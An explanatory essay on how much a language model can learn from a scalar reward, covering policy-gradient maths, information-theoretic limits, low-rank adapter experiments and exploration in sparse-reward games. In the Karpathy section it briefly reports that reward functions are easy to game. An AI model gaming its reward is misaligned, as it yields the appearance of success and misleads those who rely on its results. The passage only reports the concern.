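# How much can a machine learn from reward? Scalar reward as a training signal

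## What is a scalar reward, and how does a machine learn from one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a single number that rates the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. This number, called a scalar reward, comes from outside the learner and without explanation. Researchers have used scalar rewards to train programs that play Go and video games, robot hands that turn a Rubik's cube and, more recently, language models that work through mathematics and programming problems. Since 1950, critics have objected that one number gives a learner too little information.

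*Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) gives the example of a person looking for mobile phone reception in an unfamiliar place. The caller walks around, watches the signal indicator and stops where the reading is good enough. Each reading is a reward. The policy is the caller's rule for choosing where to walk next. In a machine, the policy is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. An episode is one search, from the first step to the end of the call.

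The return is the total reward over an episode, and the choice that leads to the highest return may not give the highest next reward. Suppose a caller who stays on the porch gets two bars at each of ten steps, for a return of 20. Another caller crosses a dip with no signal for four steps, then stands on a hill with five bars for six steps, for a return of 30. Many systems also discount rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay, so that early rewards count for more. If the only reward is for whether the call finally goes through, the return is equal to that reward. Training language models on problems with checkable answers usually takes this form.

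A phone's signal reading measures reception where the caller stands, but it doesn't show which way to walk or whether a better spot exists. Barto and Dietterich point out that "best" is a relative property. Someone looking for Adam Smith in a telephone directory recognises the name on sight and can stop, but nobody can pick the better of two spots without trying the worse one too. A reward learner therefore has to explore, and some of what it tries will turn out badly. The search becomes learning when the caller remembers the best spot they found and walks straight back to it the next time they need a signal in the same area.

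### A label, a prediction target and a reward

Most machine learning uses a more explicit signal than reward. In supervised learning, a person labels each example with the right answer. A photograph might be labelled "plane", and if the network outputs something else, training shifts it towards "plane". Pretraining, the first stage in building a language model, needs no labeller. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text, and the token that actually comes next is the right answer. *The New Associationism* (2026) groups labels and prediction targets together because the learning has the same structure and only the source of the answers differs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has objected that supervised learning never happens in nature. The paper concedes this for literal teaching by labels, but replies that other kinds of data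 can supply the targets.

Labels and next tokens specify the right output, whatever the learner did. A reward only scores the output the learner tried. If a pupil answers "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France, a label shows that the answer is Paris, whereas a reward shows only that "Lyon" scored zero.

Anyone can turn a labelled task into a reward task by scoring each answer according to its error. Barto and Dietterich see little reason to do this, because it makes the problem harder. People use rewards despite this difficulty because, in general, they can't turn a reward task into a labelled one. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game, but few people can demonstrate master-level play.

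### The policy-gradient update

The method behind most reward training of language models is the policy gradient. Ronald Williams published its basic version in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. After each action the learner changes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, as follows:

change in weights = step size × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a)

Here *a* is the action the learner took, π(a) is the probability the policy gave it, and *r* is the reward. The baseline *b* estimates the expected reward. The last term, the gradient of log π(a), is the direction of weight change that increases the action's probability fastest. The difference r − b is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage scales the change in the weights.

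The logarithm corrects for how often the policy samples each action. The gradient of log π(a) equals the gradient of π(a) divided by π(a), so an action that the policy samples often gets a proportionally smaller update each time. Without the division, frequent actions would gain probability just because they are sampled more.

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but it makes individual updates vary less around that average. The average stays the same because the baseline shifts every reward by the same amount, and since probabilities always add up to one, the effects of that shift cancel once weighted by how often each action occurs. If all rewards lie between 100 and 101, a learner with a baseline of zero pushes hard towards whatever it happened to do, and the small difference between good and bad actions emerges only after many trials. With a baseline of 100.5, better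 actions become more likely and worse ones less likely from the start.

### One question with four answers

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, and C is right. The network has a score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. All four scores start equal, so each answer has a probability of 0.25. The gradient of log π(a) with respect to the score for answer a is 1 minus that answer's probability, here 0.75. With respect to the score for any other answer, it is the negative of that other answer's probability, here −0.25.

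A label identifies C as the right answer, so C's score rises by 0.75 and each of the others falls by 0.25. A reward learner has to guess. Suppose it guesses A and receives a reward of 0. The baseline is 0.25, the success rate of random guessing, so the advantage is −0.25. Multiplying the changes that a label of A would have produced by this advantage lowers A's score by 0.1875 and raises the scores of B, C and D by 0.0625 each. The right answer therefore gains no more than the wrong answers B and D. The table gives all the cases, with a step size of one.

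| Signal | Score of the right answer | Score of the wrong answer guessed | Score of each other wrong answer | Probability of the right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | +0.75 | (no guess) | −0.25 | 47.5% |
| Reward after a correct guess | +0.5625 | (none) | −0.1875 | 41.4% |
| Reward after a failed guess | +0.0625 | −0.1875 | +0.0625 | 26.5% |

So the machine learns nearly as much from a correct guess as it would from a label, but very little from a wrong one. With a baseline of zero, it would learn nothing from a wrong guess, because r − b would be zero.

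The gain for C, averaged over the four possible guesses, is 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875, a quarter of the 0.75 that a label gives. The average loss for each wrong answer is likewise a quarter of the label's 0.25. On average, then, the reward pushes in the same direction as the label, but its push is scaled by the pass rate, which is the probability *p* that the current policy succeeds at the task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the rule for any task with right-or-wrong rewards. The gradient of expected reward is ∇p, while the gradient from a label is ∇ log p, which equals ∇p divided by p. The reward's push is therefore four times weaker than the label's at a pass rate of one in four, and a thousand times weaker at one in a thousand.

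This matters for the critique because it means that a reward for correctness does not push the learner in the wrong direction. The push is weak when success is rare, and any single update is noisy. The stronger push from a label is not always available. A language model samples a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and nobody can compute a gradient directly through that random sampling. The paper calls reinforcement learning a workaround for this problem.

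### The version for language models

When a language model learns from reward, the action is a whole written attempt, often thousands of tokens long. The log probability of an attempt is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a single advantage for the attempt multiplies the gradient of each token's log probability.

For a baseline, many earlier systems trained a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the critic in its DeepSeekMath work of 2024, which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek later applied the method at larger scale to its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. The model writes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

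advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − average(r₁, …, r_G)

If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

Methods differ in how they scale this difference. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) only multiplies it by a constant. GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, about 0.43 here, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes MaxRL, which divides by the average reward instead and gives +3 and −1. Dividing by the average cancels the factor of *p* from the four-answer example, and with enough attempts per problem the update approaches the one a label would give. MaxRL did better than RLOO and GRPO in every setting tested, which suggests that the weakening at low pass rates hurts training in practice.

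*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the reward training of language models, notes that GRPO's scaling has the side effect of producing larger advantages on problems where nearly all the attempts are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is small. If one attempt in eight is right, for example, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. But if all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

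### Where the critique comes from

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. In one simple design, a reward signal would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to recur. This is close to a verbal description of the policy gradient. Turing had experimented with one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

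He then said that if the teacher has no other means of communicating, the information that reaches the pupil "does not exceed the total number of rewards and punishments applied". His example was "Casabianca", a poem that generations of British schoolchildren memorized. A child would end up "very sore indeed" if he had to discover the text by guessing, as in Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no".

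Turing concluded that rewards and punishments can be part of teaching, but that the machine also needs "unemotional" channels through which the teacher can give orders in some language. With those channels, it would need far fewer rewards. The limit therefore applies only to a pupil that has nothing except rewards to learn from, and a modern language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text before it receives its first reward.

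The best-known modern version of the critique is Yann LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake. In March 2016, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, a post on the news site Slashdot suggested that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", according to Information Age's *DeepMind's AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook's AI chief*. He wrote that if intelligence was a cake, unsupervised learning (learning from raw data, without labels) would be the cake itself, supervised learning the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry.

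LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, gave rough estimates of how much information each training signal provides: "a few bits for some samples" from reward, ten to 10,000 bits per sample from labels, and millions from predicting the input. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) He acknowledged in the same slides that the millions are "unreliable bits", and described the comparison as "not a jab at RL". As a practical consequence of learning from reward, LeCun (2019) noted in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* that, on a set of 57 Atari games, a reward-trained system needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play to reach a level that people reach in 15 minutes.

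Reinforcement learning researchers responded to LeCun's cake analogy with their own version. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) describes DeepMind's picture of a cake covered in cherries, which made the point that an agent can have many reward signals. Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley reused the picture in 2017 to introduce a method that extracts a reward even from failure, by treating whatever happened as though it had been the goal. Both replies add rewards, so they leave LeCun's point about a single, rare number largely unaffected.

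Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, gave the complaint its current form in 2025. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every token in those three more likely, including any wrong steps.

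The group average reduces this problem. Suppose a pointless detour appears in half of the successful attempts and half of the failed ones. In the group of eight above, that is one right attempt and three wrong ones, so the detour receives one push of +0.75 and three of −0.25, which roughly cancel. Real groups seldom split so evenly, so the detour becomes more likely after some updates and less likely after others. Karpathy calls the problem noise, and that seems right.

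Karpathy does not want to give up reinforcement learning. In the same interview he called it terrible but everything before it "much worse", because a model that only imitates people cannot find solutions no person has thought of. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he also wrote on X that reward functions are easy to game and poorly suited to teaching "intellectual problem solving". He still expected reward training of language models to grow substantially.

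The critique contains three charges. The first, which Turing, LeCun and Karpathy all make, is that a reward carries little information, which would make learning slow. The second is that what a learner picks up from rewards fades quickly without repetition, much as a dog's trick tends to fade once the treats stop. The third is that rewards convey abstract concepts badly. Karpathy comes close to this charge when he tells Patel that people may learn to throw a ball by something like reinforcement learning, but do not learn problem-solving that way. The charges need separate tests, because a learner could take in very little from each trial and still keep it for good, or learn quickly but acquire only narrow habits.

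## How much information does one reward carry?

The claim that a reward carries little information is the easiest of the three charges to check, because information theory sets an exact upper limit on that information. The theory measures the information in an event by how surprising the event is. An event with probability *q* carries −log₂ *q* bits. Heads on a fair coin carries 1 bit, a one-in-eight event carries 3 bits, and a certain event carries none.

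A pass/fail reward has two possible values. If the pass rate is *p*, a success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This quantity is the entropy of the reward. It peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as success becomes very rare or nearly certain. A learner that sees only "pass" or "fail" can't get more than H(p) bits per attempt on average, whatever its learning rule. The table compares this limit with −log₂ p, the surprise of seeing the right label when the learner gave it probability p.

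| Pass rate | Pass/fail reward (average bits) | Right label (bits of surprise) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.014 |

The four-answer question from the previous section has a pass rate of 0.25. Its label carries 2 bits. The reward for a correct guess also carries 2 bits, because it identifies the answer, while the reward for a wrong guess rules out only one of the four answers and carries 0.42 bits. On average, the reward carries 0.81 bits per guess.

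The first row describes an untrained language model that guesses the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. In 100,000 guesses it can expect one success, which carries 16.6 bits, and 99,999 failures, which together carry about 1.4 bits. A label provides the 16.6 bits on the first try. Turing's comparison with Twenty Questions, if anything, overstates how much a reward conveys. A player who can halve the list with each question finds the right token in 17 questions, but a reward only shows whether a single guess is correct, so going through the list takes about 50,000 guesses on average.

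### Do rewards overtake labels when the learner is usually right?

Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy's interviewer, compared reward training with pretraining by plotting the table's last two columns as curves. The curves cross at p = 0.5. At a pass rate of 0.9, a reward seems to carry three times as much information as a label, which would make rewards the better training signal for a learner that already performs well.

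The two columns cross because H(p) is an average over success and failure, while −log₂ p is the surprise in only one case, where the answer the learner favours turns out to be right. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia and Sydney 0.1, and is well calibrated, so that answers it rates at 90% are right 90% of the time. Nine times in ten, the label for such a question confirms the favourite and carries 0.15 bits. One time in ten, the label is the other answer and carries 3.3 bits. The average is 0.47 bits, the same as a reward for guessing the favourite carries.

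With more than two candidates the label pulls ahead. Anyone who has the right answer can mark every possible guess, so the reward for one guess is only part of what the label conveys. The label's average information is:

H(label) = H(p) + (1 − p) × H(right answer, given that the guess was wrong)

The last term can't be negative, so for a well-calibrated learner, a label carries at least as much information on average as a reward, at any pass rate. If the model spreads the remaining 10% of its probability evenly over ten other cities, that term adds 0.33 bits, and the label carries 0.80 bits compared with 0.47 for the reward.

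This holds for questions with one right answer. But there are many correct ways to write a proof or a program, and one worked solution doesn't show whether a different attempt is correct. In such tasks, a reward can provide information that a demonstration doesn't.

Patel's wider argument doesn't depend on the crossing. He assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, so he also plots the curves against pass rate on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a reward carries less than half a bit during four of the five tenfold steps from a pass rate of 1 in 100,000 up to certainty. The assumption looks doubtful near the top. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1% may take as much computing as the earlier steps did, but those cuts cover only a tiny part of a logarithmic scale of pass rates.

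He is right about the low end, though, and this supports his practical advice to pretrain the model until it succeeds fairly often, then give it rewards on problems of middling difficulty. Self-play in games like Go keeps the difficulty in that range automatically, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the win rate near one half.

### Bits per token

A language model gets one reward for a whole attempt, so the reward carries far less information per token than per attempt. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates the information per token in both reinforcement learning and pretraining. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from one token of pretraining text. Knowing how common each token is lowers the figure to about 11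 bits. Once the model can also use the preceding text, the next token offers only about 3 new bits, which Ord treats as typical of most of pretraining.

Ord had to guess the length of an attempt in reward training, because the major labs don't usually publish it. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, and a later version used about 23,000. Ord took 10,000 as a round figure, which gives less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long software tasks, he started from tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR had allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, counting both what it read and what it wrote. Ord guessed that a model would write about a million tokens in a typical attempt, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens.

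Dividing 3 bits by these two rates gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million in favour of pretraining, and the gap widens as labs train models on longer tasks. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) similarly compares one bit per attempt with up to log V bits per token, where V is the vocabulary size. It treats the success of reward training as a puzzle that needs a separate explanation, which a later section discusses.

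Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less from either signal. He adds that bits differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters. He still expects a ratio this large to have practical effects, mainly on the breadth of what models learn.

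The estimate of 3 bits for pretraining probably overstates what a model retains. Ord checks it against GPT-4, which he puts at about a trillion parameters (weights) and 10 trillion training tokens. Each parameter takes up roughly 30 bits of computer storage, which leaves room for about 3 bits per token. But networks don't fill their storage. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a research post by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that density, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per token. The ratios then shrink to about 2,000 and 200,000, which are still very large.

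### Can one reward carry more than one bit?

One objection to counting bits this way is that a policy-gradient update changes every weight in the network. The update for a model with 8 billion parameters is a list of 8 billion numbers, which looks like far more than one bit.

Thinking Machines gives a short proof that an update carries no more information about the grader's standard than the advantage does, whatever the size of the model. The model wrote the attempt using only what it already had from pretraining and earlier rewards, so the gradient of the attempt's log probability contains nothing new about which answers are right. Only the advantage that multiplies this gradient depends on the grader. The proof then applies the data processing inequality, a theorem that no calculation on data can add information about the data's source.

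Suppose a lab wants to send a colleague the results of a reward-training run. The colleague already has the pretrained model, the problems, the training code and the seed of the random number generator. The lab then only needs to send the list of rewards, one bit for each attempt, and the colleague can rerun the training to get the same billions of weights.

A graded reward can carry more information than a pass-or-fail reward. If it has B equally likely levels, it carries log₂ B bits. A program tested on ten unit tests could earn a score from 0 to 10, which carries at most about 3.5 bits, and a score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score. The extra levels help only if they reflect real differences between attempts. If nearly every program passes all ten tests or none, the score carries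 little more information than a pass or fail would.

Sampling several attempts at each problem also raises the total. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as k × H(p) bits for *k* attempts, so a group of eight carries at most 8 bits. The limit is lower for a problem with a single right answer, because attempts that end in the same answer must get the same reward. If eight attempts end in M different answers, the rewards can show which one is right or that none is. These M + 1 possibilities carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits, or 3.2 bits when all eight answers differ. GRPO loses a little of this information because it treats eight passes and eight failures alike.

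The ceiling of about one bit applies to policy gradients with a pass/fail reward at the end of each attempt. Thinking Machines points out that other reinforcement learning algorithms could learn much more from each attempt, for example by training the learner to predict what it will observe. The extra information then comes from the observations, and the reward still carries no more than its entropy.

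### How small an update is enough?

If a training run delivers so few bits, a small change to the network should be able to hold them. Researchers can test this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes the original network and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix W, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and the rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so updating a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

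Thinking Machines compared adapters of different ranks with full training, which changes every weight. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using rewards for correct answers on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder one. They chose Llama because Alibaba's Qwen models had seen pretraining data that improved their mathematics, which would have made it harder to tell what the model learned from the rewards. They tried a range of learning rates (step sizes) for each adapter, and even the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full training.

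The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters. The argument about repeated answers lowers that limit to about 50,000 bits, because 32 attempts at a problem with one right answer carry at most about 5 bits. Thinking Machines also counted 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason from rewards without first imitating worked solutions. Thinking Machines predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

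A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a bigger and generally harder collection of problems. Performance improved almost identically at every rank and with full training. The model also learned the same behaviors in both cases, such as backtracking and checking earlier steps.

In supervised training on large datasets, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, at a point that depended on their rank. So adapters can run out of capacity, but the reward runs showed no sign of this even with the smallest adapter.

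These experiments show that a small change to the weights is enough to match full training. They don't show that training used the reward information efficiently, because the adapters and the fully trained models got the same kind of reward and may have wasted similar shares of it. They also don't confirm the figure of 320,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter can store 6 million bits, so it could have matched full training even if the run had delivered ten times as much information.

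### Learning from rewards with 13 parameters

Morris and colleagues went much smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, first splits each frozen weight matrix W into its main directions, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. It then changes the matrix along those directions:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W, and P₁ to Pᵤ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Different weight matrices can share these numbers, so an update to the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

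Training on reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% with only 13 trainable parameters, which take up 208 bits. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

The team then trained on harder problems and tested the models on six sets, from GSM8K to AIME. The table gives the average accuracy.

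| Model | Untrained | About 200 parameters trained | About 100,000 trained | All trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | 43.7% | 55.0% | 59.5% |

The number of parameters that need training depends a good deal on the starting model. For the two Instruct models, training about 200 parameters gave 80% or more of the gain from full training. For the Math model it gave only 29%, and even training 100,000 parameters left the model 4.5 points short of full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen similar problems in pretraining.

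The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned from training 13 parameters. In the harder-problem experiments, the same model's GSM8K score before training is listed as 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier work, and training 13 parameters raises it only to 91.8%. The 12-point gap between the two baselines suggests that the score depends heavily on the test set-up and that part of the larger gain came from adapting to it. The harder problems are better evidence of a real improvement, because training 13 parameters raised the model's score on a set of 500 MATH problems from 64.6% to 74.6%.

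Morris and colleagues attribute reward training's advantage over supervised training to the way reward separates what matters from what doesn't. Over many attempts, reward reinforces the features that help to earn it, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. A written solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the learner has to absorb its wording and layout along with its reasoning. They conclude that reward training makes "fundamentally more information-dense updates".

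But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the reward-trained model learned from its own writing while the supervised model imitated solutions from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training might behave differently if the model had written the solutions itself.

The model may also have needed more than 208 bits of information from its rewards, because a small result can take a lot of information to find. A pollster who asks a million people a yes-or-no question collects up to a million bits and ends up with one percentage, accurate to about three digits, which takes roughly 10 bits to record. The GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each, so its 90,000 rewards carried up to 90,000 bits. The size of the final update limits what the model stored, but we can't tell from it how much of the reward information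 the search used and how much it wasted.

Thirteen numbers can't hold everything a model needs to know to do arithmetic, so the model must have had most of the skill already. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may mainly change the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They tested only mathematics and caution that the results may not carry over to fields such as science or creative writing.

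### What small updates imply for new problems

A small update also has an advantage: it has little room for memorised answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this into a mathematical guarantee. A generalisation bound is a minimum for a model's accuracy on new problems from the same source as its training problems. For pass/fail rewards, the bound equals the accuracy on the training problems minus this penalty:

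(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2m]

C is the size of the compressed update in bits, *m* is the number of training problems, *n* is the number of attempts per problem used to measure accuracy, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, here 5%. The reasoning is a form of Occam's razor. Only 2^C updates fit into C bits. If there are far more training problems than bits, it is very unlikely that any of those updates does well on the problems by luck.

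This works only if the update is tiny. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a plainer account of the same research, reports that with 500,000 problems, the update must fit in a few kilobytes to keep the penalty to about 10 points. Even a rank-1 adapter is more than 500 times too big, and its penalty would exceed 100 points, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

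To get under the budget, Zhu and colleagues first used rewards to train a teacher, Qwen3.5-4B with a rank-64 adapter. They then trained a TinyLoRA student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, a technique called distillation (covered in a later section). Finally, they rounded each of the student's 3,984 trainable numbers to one of five values and compressed the result. The compressed updates ranged from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for writing database queries, all under a kilobyte.

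In mathematics, with 7,726 bits and 456,285 problems, the formula gives a penalty of 8.6 points. Estimating the training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems adds another 2.2 points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's. The students had therefore learned something that carries over to new problems of the same kind. The team also tested each student on the other three subjects, with separate guarantees. In nine of the twelve pairings, the guaranteed accuracy was still higher than the untrained model's.

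The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Each teacher had made about 100,000 attempts (200 training steps of 64 problems, with eight attempts at each problem), so it had received up to about 100,000 bits of pass/fail reward. Most of what it gained from that reward fits into fewer than 8,000 bits.

The student learned from the teacher's token-by-token feedback, and rewards alone might not have found such a compact update. When Zhu and colleagues trained a student of the same size directly on rewards, the guaranteed accuracy dropped by 15% on average. The formula doesn't depend on how the update was found, so C can be small even if the search was long and wasteful.

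### Does a denser reward need a bigger update?

If rank-1 adapters suffice because rewards carry so few bits, then training on a reward with more bits should require a higher rank. Gernitis tested this prediction in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density* (2026), a Stanford course project that trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH using GRPO and three kinds of reward. The first was a single pass/fail reward for the final answer. The second was a score for each reasoning step from a separate model that rated whether the step looked sound. The third and densest was a reward for every token, based on the probability a larger model assigned to it. The project tested each reward at five ranks from 1 to 256 and with full training, and ran each setup three times, for 54 runs in all.

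The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems. The table compares the smallest adapter with full training.

| Reward | Accuracy at rank 1 | Accuracy with full training |
|---|---|---|
| One per attempt | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| One per reasoning step (best point in training) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| One per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

With every reward, rank 1 did about as well as full training, and higher ranks brought no consistent improvement. The sparsest reward produced the best models, perhaps because it was the only one that depended on whether the answer was right. The step-by-step reward increased with the number of steps, so the model wrote more of them until it ran out of space before giving an answer and its accuracy fell to zero.

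Gernitis concludes that the difficulty of optimisation, not the amount of information, determines how large an adapter needs to be, but the evidence is too thin to support this. With only 100 test problems, differences of about five points could be noise. The runs were also short, at 1,600 attempts of up to 1,536 tokens each. Even at one bit per token, the densest reward would have delivered at most 2.5 million bits. On Gernitis's rough figures, a rank-1 adapter for this model has between 170,000 and 1.7 million parameters and can store 0.3 to 3.4 million bits, so it may never have reached its capacity.

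In the experiment, a rank-1 adapter performed just as well with a reward that arrived hundreds of times more often. Its success with pass/fail rewards is therefore poor evidence, though a popular argument, that those rewards carry little information. That claim rests on the entropy calculation.

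## Why is learning slow when reward is rare or comes only at the end?

A pass/fail reward provides a full bit of information only when the learner succeeds about half the time. A learner that rarely succeeds has two problems. It has to find a reward before it can learn from one (exploration), and then work out which of its actions earned the reward (credit assignment). A method that solves one problem may not help with the other.

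### A lock with 20 switches

Imagine a lock with 20 switches, each set to left or right. Only one combination opens it. In each episode the learner sets all the switches and tries the handle, and it gets a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. There are 2²⁰ combinations, so random play opens the lock once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. After that many episodes, there is still a 37% chance that the lock has never opened.

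If someone grades each switch separately, the learner knows the whole combination after one episode, because each switch has only two positions and a wrong setting reveals the right one. Learning takes longer if the reward is only the number of correct switches, but 20 episodes are still enough, because the learner can change one switch per episode and see whether the total rises or falls. However, both kinds of grader must already know the combination.

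Each extra switch doubles the length of a blind search. But a learner that already sets each switch correctly 90% of the time opens the lock about once in eight episodes.

In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) point out that adding a constant to every reward would remove the zeros without making the task easier. The zeros therefore don't explain why the lock is hard. The paper proposes measuring "information sparsity" with I(A; Z | S), the average information that an action A carries about the return Z that follows, given the situation S in which the learner acts. A task is information-sparse if this quantity is close to zero for every policy the learner might start with. In the lock, the last switch determines the return if the other 19 are right, but a random player reaches that position only once in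 524,288 episodes on average, and in almost every other situation the choice of action doesn't affect the return.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known example of the exploration problem is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches a pyramid for treasure. The first reward is a key. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump past an enemy and climb a third ladder (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each stage. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) estimates that random play earns about one reward in half a million steps.

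*Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C, a standard policy-gradient method, still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. At the usual four frames per action, a random player would have found the key about a hundred times in that time. Either the network's play had become less varied than random play, or a hundred finds in 50 million actions were too few to learn from. When the researchers also rewarded the agent for reaching locations they had chosen in the first room, its average score rose to 400.

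Another approach was to give the learner a bonus for novelty. In random network distillation, one network learns to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is large on unfamiliar screens, and the learner receives that error as extra reward. According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), the bonus is enough for short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object or avoid it, but not for plans that span a whole level. To finish the first level, the player must save two keys for the last two doors, which means giving up the immediate reward for opening doors that are easier to find.

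Salimans and Chen got further by changing where each episode began. They recorded one 15-minute game and started the agent just before the end of it. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recorded score from that point, they moved the start a little earlier. In the lock, this would mean starting with 19 switches already correct, then 18, and so on. The total work then grows with the square of the number of switches instead of doubling with each one. The agent eventually scored 74,500 from the beginning of the game, slightly more than the 71,500 in the recording. But when the game repeated the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, the agent's average score fell to 10,000.

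Go-Explore, a method from Uber AI, needed no human demonstration. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that earlier algorithms lost track of promising situations, and that their random actions kept them from getting back to them. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it by restoring a saved state of the game, acts randomly from there and adds any new situations to the archive. It then trains a policy on the best routes it has found, working backwards from the end much as Salimans and Chen did.

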